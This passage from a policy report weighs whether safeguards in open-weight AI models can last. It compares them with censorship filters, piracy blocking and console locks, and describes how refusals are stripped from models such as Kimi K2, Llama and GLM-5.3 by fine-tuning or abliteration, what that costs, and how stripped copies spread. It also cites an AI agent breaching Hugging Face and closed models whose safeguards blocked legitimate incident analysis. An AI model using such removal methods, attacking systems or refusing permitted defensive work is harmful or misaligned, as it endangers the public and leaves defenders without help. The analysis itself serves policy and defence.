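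The researchers used data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. Everybody faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They checked whether people who had often used the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than people who had rarely or never used them.

| Sites blocked | Other piracy sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
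| 1 (2012) | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fewer visits to sites that store files, but no fall at torrent sites | About 8 per cent more visits |
| 53 (2014) | Fewer visits | 7 to 12 per cent more visits |

All three rounds greatly reduced visits to the blocked sites. Among the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay, average monthly visits fell from 231 to 12. Their visits to other torrent sites, which help users download files from one another, rose from 80 to 103, replacing only a small part of the lost visits. These figures do not measure how much piracy fell, because someone can download many files in one visit.

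Danaher and colleagues think the larger rounds of blocking worked better because they made it harder to relearn how to pirate. People who lose one site probably know another, but if they lose all their usual sites, they have to find a new one, learn how to use it and risk infecting their computer. A Netflix subscription may then seem like less trouble. Fear of being caught seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced torrent use in 2013 too. Only the sites that store files lost visitors, and several of the blocked sites had been directories of links to them.

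The effect was real but small. In 2014, people who had used the blocked sites made one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier report by Smith on the same round, put the fall in piracy among affected users at 22 per cent. The 2020 paper makes no claim about how much visits to unblocked sites fell, because heavy users had already begun visiting them less before the block. It also followed people for only three months after each round, so it cannot rule out that they later found new sites. The researchers' centre receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, although the researchers say that nobody outside the team had any control over the work.

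### Does a rule have to stop everyone?

In the 1990s, many writers argued that governments could not regulate the internet because users could always find a way round the rules or a server in another country. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that these sceptics exaggerated how different the internet was from other cross-border activity and underestimated ordinary legal tools and technology. He and Lawrence Lessig, another American legal scholar, also rejected the idea that a rule fails if some people can evade it. A rule that makes something more expensive or less convenient will reduce how much of it people do, which is enough for many purposes.

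In the studies from China and Britain, nearly everyone could have got round the filter, but many people did not. How hard the filter was to get round mattered less than what people could do instead. When The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users moved to similar sites. When China blocked Instagram, which had no close substitute there, users turned to VPNs. After larger rounds of blocking in Britain, some people found it easier to pay for a legal service.

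But the argument assumes that whoever sets the rule wants to reduce an activity and can tolerate what remains. That is reasonable for film piracy, where each person who stops may bring the industry a little more money, and for a government that fears mass protest, which needs large numbers. The assumption is not reasonable for harm that one person can cause alone, such as releasing a dangerous virus.

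### A filter that stops 95 per cent

Suppose a million people would use a service if it were not filtered, and a filter stops 95 per cent of them. If each user costs a film company £1 a month, the filter cuts the company's losses from £1 million a month to £50,000. The 50,000 people who still get through are a nuisance, but the filter is still useful to the company.

Now suppose that ten of the million want the service to help them carry out an attack. If the filter stops each of them 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through. With 100 such people, the chance is over 99 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent with only ten such people, the filter would have to stop each of them about 99.9 per cent of the time.

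However, most people who plan an attack may fail even if they get past the filter, because they lack the skill or materials or give up. If each person who reaches the service has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out the attack, stopping 95 per cent of them cuts the overall risk by 95 per cent, just as it cut the film company's losses.

This changes if the determined people are better at getting through than everyone else. If the filter stops only two of the ten, its overall success rate is still 95 per cent, because ten people in a million barely affect it.

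| | No filter | Stops 95% of everyone | Stops 95% overall, but 20% of the determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who get through, of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | About 50,000 |
| Film company's monthly loss | £1 million | £50,000 | About £50,000 |
| Determined people who get through, of 10 | 10 | 0.5 on average | 8 |
| Risk of an attack | 1% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

In the last column, the filter is as good as before for the film company but reduces the risk of an attack by only a fifth. Someone who measured only the share of users the filter stopped would not notice the difference.

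These numbers are invented, but the people who get round filters tend to be those who most want to. In China, people who get round the filter have more money and more interest in foreign affairs than those who don't. Instagram users who kept posting after the block had received more likes and comments before it than those who stopped, and the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay were more likely to turn to VPNs than lighter users. None of these studies covered people planning serious harm, so we can't tell from them how many such people a filter would stop. Some would no doubt be impulsive or incompetent and give up as other people do.

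According to Roberts, the Chinese government leaves most ordinary users to the inconvenience of the firewall. It also uses threats and punishment, mainly against the people who worry it most, who are journalists, activists and people with large online followings. The government has to identify these people in order to target them.

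## What happened to filters installed on the user's own device?

Filtering software on a user's own computer or phone is a closer precedent for safeguards in open-weight models than the Great Firewall is. A person who downloads an open-weight model holds its safeguards too, whereas the Great Firewall runs on equipment that the people it filters cannot access.

### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered computer makers to include a filter called Green Dam with every computer sold in mainland China after 1 July. People there had bought nearly 40 million computers the year before. The stated aim was to protect young people from harmful material. *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), by the CECC, a US commission that follows human rights in China, describes the order. Buyers did not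 have to run the program, and it was unclear whether manufacturers had to install it or could just put a disc in the box.

Green Dam checked web addresses against lists and looked for nudity in online pictures by flagging large areas of skin colour. It also scanned what the user typed in other programs, including documents that never left the computer and so were beyond the reach of any network filter. If it found a forbidden phrase, such as an obscenity or a reference to Falun Gong, it closed the program the user was typing in.

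*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) reported two serious security flaws, found in less than 12 hours of testing. One let any website the user visited take control of the computer. The researchers also decrypted the lists of banned words, which Green Dam's makers had scrambled without a secret key. The makers released a corrected version within days, and the researchers found another serious flaw in it in just over an hour.

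Removing Green Dam took no special skill. It came with an uninstaller that worked for anyone who knew the administrator password, although it left some activity logs behind. A website soon published instructions for resetting the password, and Green Dam's makers responded by adding the site to its blocklist.

The ministry postponed the requirement on 30 June, the day before the deadline. On 13 August the minister, Li Yizhong, said that ordinary consumers would have a free choice. A US embassy message from the next day, published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), attributes the retreat to objections from industry, the Chinese public and foreign governments.

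Schools and internet cafes still had to use the filter, but some schools in Beijing removed it within weeks. One school told Internet News that the filter conflicted with most of the software used to run the school (*Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?*, 2009). By October, OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) described schools and cafes that had uninstalled the filter or never had it.

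The government gave up so early that nobody knows how many households would have kept Green Dam. In online polls on four Chinese web portals, more than four in five people said they would not use it or would uninstall it. These polls may overstate how many would have done so, because they attract people with strong opinions and people don't always act on their opinions. Many of the Beijing students who were offered a free circumvention tool never got round to activating it. The schools are better evidence, since they removed the filter despite an order to keep it. Its collateral damage fell on the people who ran the computers, and they could end it by removing the filter.

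### The word lists inside TOM-Skype

TOM-Skype was a Chinese version of Skype, the calling and chat program. According to a conference report by Jones (2011) in *USENIX Workshop on Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI ’11)*, people in China who tried to download Skype were redirected to TOM-Skype. The program checked chat messages on the user's own computer against a list of banned words. Most versions also reported blocked messages to a server in China.

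In 2011 Knockel, Crandall and Saia analyzed several versions of the program in *Three Researchers, Five Conjectures* and decrypted every word list they found. Later versions used stronger encryption, but the program had to read the list to use it, so the key was also on the user's computer. Some entries named places where protesters planned to meet, such as a McDonald's in Chengdu. Another list of 158 terms, mostly about the demolition of homes in Beijing, triggered a report without blocking the message.

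In the newest versions, the filter was a separate program that ran alongside the chat software, but the study does not show that users removed it. Knockel and colleagues put the number of TOM-Skype users at over 80 million, and most of them probably never looked for the list.

The company also kept some control after people installed the program, because each copy fetched new word lists from the company's servers. For *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues collected the lists the same way every day for over a year and a half. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such connection to the copies people have downloaded.

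A business decision ended TOM-Skype's filter. By November 2013, Skype's owner, Microsoft, had changed its Chinese partner, and researchers at the University of New Mexico found no extra censorship or surveillance in the new partner's software. They noted that Microsoft could still censor messages passing through its servers.

### WeChat's filter on the server

WeChat, the dominant chat app in China, filters messages on servers run by its owner, Tencent, so researchers have no list to decrypt. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), the Canadian research group Citizen Lab sent messages between its own accounts and noted which ones arrived. It tried 26,821 keywords that researchers had earlier extracted from Chinese apps that filtered on the device.

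In private chats in June 2016, the app blocked only two of the sampled phrases, the name Falun Gong in simplified and traditional characters. By August it let both through. It blocked more in group chats, where some rules applied only to combinations of terms. A message containing "six four" (the date of the Tiananmen crackdown), "student" and "democracy movement" was blocked, although each term got through alone. The method could not find banned phrases that were missing from the sample. Users had even less information about what was banned, because neither the sender nor the recipient was told that a message had been blocked.

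The filter applied to any account registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, even if its owner travelled abroad or later switched to a foreign number. Tencent also checked images and files, according to Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020).

WeChat users cannot delete a filter that runs on Tencent's computers, but they can still try to get past it by rewording their messages. Knockel and colleagues had seen people in Chinese web forums write "32 + 32" or "8 squared" to avoid the number 64, another reference to 4 June. Such rewording can get past a list of banned words whether the list is kept on the user's device or on a server. Moving the filter to a server protects it from inspection and removal, but the operator still has to keep up with new wording.

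### One broken lock and everyone else's copy

Each owner of a computer with Green Dam would have had to remove it separately, whereas one person who breaks the copy protection on a film can give everyone else an unprotected copy.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some users will manage to copy any widely distributed work, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link them. If these assumptions hold, copy protection can at best delay the first unprotected copy. The paper uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share such copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends.

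The argument depends on how many people have the work. Suppose one buyer in a million can defeat a lock and is willing to share the result. The chance that at least one buyer is such a person is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 buyers and over 99.99 per cent with 10 million. Biddle and colleagues left military and industrial secrets out of their argument because few people ever receive them.

People can share the method of breaking a lock, not just the unlocked work. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if what someone learned by breaking one device also worked on the others, which they termed "break once, break everywhere". Their example was the DVD. Code for defeating its protection spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law prohibited such tools. Open-weight models have both weaknesses, since a method that removes the safeguards from one copy works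 on every copy, and people can also share versions with the safeguards already removed.

Biddle and colleagues thought even a weak lock works well when people share only within small, isolated groups, because each group needs its own expert to break it. But a sophisticated lock makes little difference if everyone can immediately find and download an unlocked copy. Copyright owners therefore went after the means of finding copies, with some success. When courts made the file-sharing service Napster police its central index, the numbers of files and users both fell.

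Seltzer, in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance*, followed this contest up to 2011 and treated it as a preview of internet censorship. After Napster, developers spread the index across users' computers. The US Supreme Court later ruled against Grokster, one of the companies involved. Grokster went out of business, but its software could keep working without the company. Record companies also filed complaints against more than 30,000 people. Seltzer concluded that copyright censorship is often "ineffective at thwarting infringement, but not ineffectual", since it burdens lawful speakers and companies developing new technology.

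She also saw a limit to the comparison. Millions of people want a new film, so somebody will break its lock and many others will share it, but a banned political essay may never attract enough interest for that to happen.

A model without refusals is probably like the film, because one copy can serve everyone the original refused, whatever they wanted from it. Someone who removes a model's refusals so that it will write violent fiction may post a copy that also answers questions about weapons. A safeguard that covered only a small area of virology would annoy far fewer people, so fewer would have a reason to break it.

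### Consoles that stayed locked

Game console makers try to stop owners from running unapproved software, mainly to prevent piracy. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The Xbox One came out in 2013. Researchers gained control of part of its software in 2024, but nobody publicly broke its lowest-level protection until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a way to do it.

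Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner might attack it. A custom chip checked the software from the moment the power came on, and it treated everything it read from storage or memory as untrusted. To counter "break once, break everywhere", Microsoft also gave the layers of software separate protections and changing keys. As Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains, breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones.

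Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that Gaasedelen had to build his own instruments and restart consoles up to millions of times. The flaw is in code that is permanently part of the chip, so Microsoft cannot repair the early consoles it affects. By the time he broke the lock, newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One, so the lock had lasted for most of the time Microsoft needed it.

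Other locks failed much sooner. Prado, in *Breaking the console*, describes a mistake in the PlayStation 3 that let researchers calculate the secret key Sony used to approve software. One of them published it, so anyone could then approve software for consoles that accepted the key. Prado adds that manufacturers rely on a control outside the device too. The owner of a modified PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network, which many players value more than running unapproved programs.

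The Xbox One shows that a control can keep working for years on a device owned by the person it restricts. But that control depended on secrets inside a chip and on the manufacturer deciding which hardware could run the software. People who download open weights can read every number in them and run the model on any suitable computer. A developer could supply encrypted weights that worked only on locked hardware, but those weights would no longer be open.

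### A limit with no file to delete

A good objection to using device filters as a precedent for open models is that removing a limit trained into a model might damage the model. The weights that produce a refusal also help to produce translations and computer code. Green Dam, by contrast, was a separate program, and a computer worked just as well without it, or better in the case of the Beijing schools.

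Biddle and colleagues considered watermarks, a control that was mixed into the product in a similar way. A watermark is a hidden mark spread through a recording, and a music player could refuse to play a marked song unless the listener had a licence. They knew of no watermark that could survive simple changes to the recording. The mark and the music occupied the same data, but the music did not depend on the mark. Listeners lost little when somebody removed it because they were not supposed to hear it.

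Developers of AI models have a similar difficulty, because they want a safeguard to leave answers to harmless questions unchanged. The better they achieve this, the less the rest of the model may depend on the safeguard. Storing the two in the same weights therefore doesn't by itself make them inseparable.

For the objection to hold, training would have to tie the limit to the abilities an attacker wants, so that weakening the limit ruins those abilities. Damage elsewhere might not matter, since someone who wants help making a poison may not care that the model has become bad at French. The damage would also have to be expensive to repair, because the attacker can retrain the model to restore what it lost. Both conditions would have to hold for every method of tampering, including those the most skilled attackers think of, since other people can download whatever they produce.

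The research reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* suggests that ordinary refusal training does not create such a tie. Researchers disagree about whether other kinds of training can.

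## What does it cost to remove safeguards from open weights, and how far do the results spread?

Researchers first measured the cost of removing refusals in 2023, and it was low. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, recounts the two best-known results in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist use of AI. Qi and colleagues stripped the refusals from a commercial model with ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning. The model's owner had kept the weights and sold fine-tuning as a service, so a safeguard in the weights could fail even when no outsider had them. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent, so a business could damage a model's safeguards by accident.

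Lermen and colleagues worked with Meta's Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). For less than $200, on one graphics card, they cut its refusal rate on harmful requests to about 1 per cent.

Both models are out of date. Developers have since had three years to improve refusal training, and Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, has 40 times as many parameters as that version of Llama 2. If better training or greater size had made refusals much harder to remove, removing them should now cost far more.

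### Removing some refusals from Kimi K2

The security company Cracken AI wanted a model for authorised attacks, in which specialists break into a client's systems at its request to find weaknesses. Ordinary models refused too much of this work. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) describe altering Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They changed the weights directly, without fine-tuning, and tried to remove only the refusals about cybersecurity.

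| Subject of the request | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% |
| Privacy violation | 100% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 100% | 56% |
| Violence | 100% | 75% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the researchers' own set of questions. The refusal rate for cybercrime questions from public tests fell less, from 88 to 51 per cent. A program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so neither result shows how useful the answers were.

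Removing all refusals was easier than removing only those on one subject. The team's first attempts removed refusals of all kinds. Variants of Kimi K2 that other people had published with the safeguards removed also refused few requests, at most 20 per cent on any subject.

Hadetskyi and colleagues then tried one fixed version of their method on 24 models, including Kimi K2. This took about 600 hours on a high-end AI processor. If such a processor rents for $3 an hour, the total is $1,800, or an average of $75 a model, although a model as large as Kimi K2 must have cost more than that. The specialists' wages would probably have cost more than the computing.

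Two of the models, Mistral-Large and GLM-4.7, kept their refusals. Size did not predict which models would resist, but the type of safety training and the model's design were better predictors. The researchers did not adapt their method to each model, though a determined attacker could, so these two may be less secure than they seem.

The altered models lost little general knowledge. On a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the worst loss was 2.8 percentage points, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.6. An exam of this kind may miss damage that would show up in a long piece of work, such as breaking into a network. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used more practical tests in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They removed refusals from a small OpenAI model they had adapted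 for military use. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. Hadley is more cautious, saying that stripped models can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals, but a loss of about 2 per cent would deter hardly anyone.

### GLM-5.3 and a price of about $1,200

The potential harm from removing safeguards grew in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai that sells closed models. They reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits, meaning code that uses a software flaw to attack a computer. In one test, it built an exploit for known flaws in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts.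 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded in 56.

In the team's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. That comparison may make Anthropic's training look more effective than it is, because the company also screens requests to its hosted models.

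The blogger Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, puts the cost of completely removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200 (*Open weights, no brakes*, 2026). Once the safeguards were gone, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of Anthropic's tests.

This is several times what Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023, but the model is also far more capable. A criminal group could easily afford it, and only one person has to pay, because others can copy the modified weights.

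### Why the knowledge survives

Refusal training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone who wants a dangerous answer doesn't need to supply any dangerous information.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers often use fine-tuning to remove refusals and seldom to teach a model new harmful skills, so fine-tuning may not be necessary. To test this, they suppressed the internal activity linked to refusal in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, without teaching it anything about the subjects it would be tested on. On three sets of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 5 to 97 per cent, from 7 to 97 per cent and from 13 to 85 per cent.

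An attack counted as successful if any one of 96 altered versions of the model answered, so a person using a single altered version would probably get fewer answers. However, someone with the weights can make as many versions as they like and keep the best.

Andy Arditi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusal was spread more widely through the largest recent models, so attackers had to change more of each model. Refusal was still separate enough from general knowledge that attackers could remove it without greatly lowering the models' exam scores.

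This also explains why what it takes to remove a safeguard has little to do with how dangerous the capability behind it is. Refusing to write an insult and refusing to write malicious software are both tendencies to decline, even though writing malicious software requires knowledge that is much harder to acquire.

### Kimi K3's missing refusals

Some models have few refusals to remove. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network.

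Kimi K3 was limited by its ability. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so real companies should be harder to attack. In a second test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on.

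The two institutes tested only cyber tasks, and Kimi K3 may well refuse other requests. But weak refusals are common. Hadley's organisation put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open, and got a full refusal only 57 per cent of the time. Models complied 17 per cent of the time when the user stated a wish to do harm, and 42 per cent of the time when the same request came from someone claiming to be a researcher. Two of the 27 were variants with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

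An account of durability that considers only tampering would overstate how much protection the original models gave. Removing a model's safeguards makes the most difference when the model reliably refused harmful requests to begin with.

### Thousands of variants, millions of downloads

Most people who use models stripped of their safeguards download them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Uploaders usually label them with terms such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

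*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site held more than 6,500 models with such labels by July. The security company ThreatDown found that the number of new guardrail-free models uploaded per month rose from 75 in July 2025 to 822 in April 2026.

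ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* reports 22 million downloads of 6,644 guardrail-free models in 30 days. That averages about 3,300 per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of the downloads. The number of users must be much smaller, because one person can download the same model many times and automated systems download models too. ThreatDown sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

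*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a broader definition and identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing how models descended from one another. The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. But the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, had no refusal training when its developer released it, so the figure overstates the number of stripped variants. On the other hand, counts of public pages miss copies that people keep privately or share by other routes.

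Removing refusals no longer takes much skill either. *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models* reports on a free program that automates the work. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. People who don't want to run a stripped model themselves can subscribe to a company that hosts them, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*.

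These numbers are weak evidence about harm. Weidmann maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and the work of Cracken AI and the military researchers shows that such demand exists. ThreatDown found that criminals increasingly relied on rented access to mainstream models and ordinary cloud services, which suggests that many of them don't use a special model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release (reported in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

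A month is a short time, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model helped to write the code. Hadley argues that court cases come months or years after the conduct they concern. His organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, but he doesn't say how many involved models with their safeguards removed. So far, the evidence that these models are widely distributed is much stronger than the evidence that they have been seriously misused.

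### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It leaves room for a model stripped of refusals but not designed for any of these purposes, and most uploaders can say that theirs is a general tool that answers everything.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that a month later the same uploader still offered other models with their safeguards removed. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which by the uploader's own account refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, though users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. Other people's models that were openly described as tools for cyber attacks also remained, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it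 on ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

If the company acts mainly on a model's description, uploaders can comply by changing the description. A stricter host could test each model and remove those that answer dangerous requests, however they are described. It would then have to decide what to do about models such as Kimi K3, which complied with requests for cyberattacks before anyone had altered it.

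Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the results to everyone through a popular website. The history of piracy gives his argument some support. Napster's users and files declined after courts made it police its central index, and British blocking orders affected behaviour more when they covered dozens of sites. Removing one model out of more than 6,500 is closer to blocking The Pirate Bay alone, when users could easily find similar sites.

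Even thoroughly removing stripped models would mostly deter people who were browsing or curious. Anyone who already had a copy would keep it, and small groups could exchange files directly. Security specialists would also lose a convenient source of models for investigating flaws, a use that Woodward himself considers valuable. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, takes the contrary view that the benefits of stripped models do not outweigh their risks (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

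### Renting enough hardware

The largest models are too big for almost any home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. That is more than the 1.1 terabytes on the server Hadetskyi and colleagues used, which had eight expensive AI processors. Most people who download the weights therefore cannot run them without renting equipment.

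Hadley calls this a logistics barrier and warns against mistaking it for a safety feature. Two such servers would cost $48 an hour at the rate of $3 per processor assumed above. That is too much for casual use, but a criminal group could pay it for a few days. One operator could also run a copy without safeguards in a country with lax rules and sell access to others.

A model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's total. By the same calculation, its weights need 160 gigabytes, which would fit on two of the eight processors in that server. Yet GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits, which Kimi K3 had failed to do in a similar test a few weeks earlier. Limiting access to large servers would have hindered Kimi K3, the weaker attacker, more than GLM-5.3.

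Hadley wants cloud companies and other firms that run models for customers to make proportionate checks on anyone who uses models stripped of their safeguards on a large scale. This would restore some control at the deployment layer. It might work against the subscription services, which have a company, a payment system and a public website. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the $20 service lets customers add their own filters and is working on ways to prevent violence, but has no robust identity checks yet.

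Checks on people who rent a bare server would be harder. The cloud company knows who pays, but it can't tell what they ask the model unless it inspects their work. Many customers run open models to keep medical records or business plans private. A check on the customer's identity could also miss the real user. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens) reports that two security companies found hundreds of running models without guardrails during 293 days of research. The researchers warned that hackers could easily take over computers that run open models and use them for spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), in which case the registered customer would be one of the victims.

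### Decisions before publication

The developer can still choose whether and when to publish the weights, and which tests to run first. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. It gave selected security partners early access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's results suggest that this work did not strengthen the safeguards much, although the partners may have used the two weeks to repair their own software.

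Hadley would require developers to try removing their own safeguards and publish the result before releasing a powerful model. He thinks a competent team could do this in a few weeks, and he knows of no major open release that included such a test. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is dangerous, he would restrict or cancel the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, similarly propose several levels of access, with full publication only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. They have little faith in licence terms. People connected with the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

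Testing a model before release costs little compared with training it, and would give governments and buyers information they now lack. Making publication depend on the result is much more contentious. If one company holds a model back, a company in another country may publish something similar. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes UK AISI's finding that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems.

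A delay can help with this strengthening, so that argument is weaker than it sounds. Before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Each month before attackers had a comparable model gave more time for repairs.

But only the defenders on Anthropic's list had that chance. ORF Middle East estimates that a few hundred organisations have access to the most capable American cyber models, and argues that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open ones. Hugging Face had this problem when an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company first tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai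 model, on its own computers.

There is also a political objection. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent the concentration of power. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in restrictions on open models, but the British and American institutes, which have no such interest, also found in their tests of Kimi K3 that its safeguards permitted cyberattacks.

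Arditi, whose research made direct removal of refusals possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He has called for something between a model its developer fully controls and one with almost no limits. The altered Kimi K2 is a rough example, since it helped with most security work in its makers' tests and still refused 88 per cent of requests on chemical and biological subjects in public tests. If developers published models like this for security professionals, fewer people would have a reason to make or share fully stripped copies, although someone could still remove the remaining refusals.

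## Can training make safeguards hard to remove?

In the cases described so far, removing an open model's refusals cost between a few dollars and about $1,200. Several research groups have tried to raise that cost by changing how developers train the safeguard. Some aim to make dangerous knowledge hard to access, and others aim to make any tampering ruin the model.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed an early method in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They assumed that outsiders would sooner or later get powerful models' weights, through publication or a leak, so they wanted a last line of defence in the weights themselves. A self-destructing model would work normally for its intended uses, but adapting it to a harmful use would be so hard that an attacker might as well start from scratch. The attacker might need many more examples of the harmful task,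 or much more computing power because the model learned it slowly.

Their method simulates the attack during training. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, measures how well the copy does, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do worse. This is a form of meta-learning, training that shapes how a model will learn later. In a small test, it largely prevented an older type of language model, similar to Google's BERT, from learning to identify people's gender, while the model could still learn to classify their professions. Simpler training against the harmful task, without the simulated attack, did little to make the attack harder. A chatbot is much larger and people can ask it for almost anything, so the test gave little idea of whether the method would work on one.

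### Scrambling the model's representations

Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called representations. A developer can try to disrupt the representations of harmful subjects without changing the rest.

RepNoise, a method that Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to turn its representations of harmful material into something close to random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They also warned that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the safeguard.

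Other methods vary the idea. Representation rerouting pushes the representations of harmful requests away from those the original model would have produced. Latent adversarial training disturbs the representations during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway. SEAM, a newer self-destructing method that Kuo and colleagues describe, arranges the weights so that each step towards harmful behaviour also makes the model worse at ordinary work. If SEAM worked, removing the safeguard would damage abilities the attacker wants to keep, which does not seem to happen with ordinary refusal training.

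### TAR's two losses

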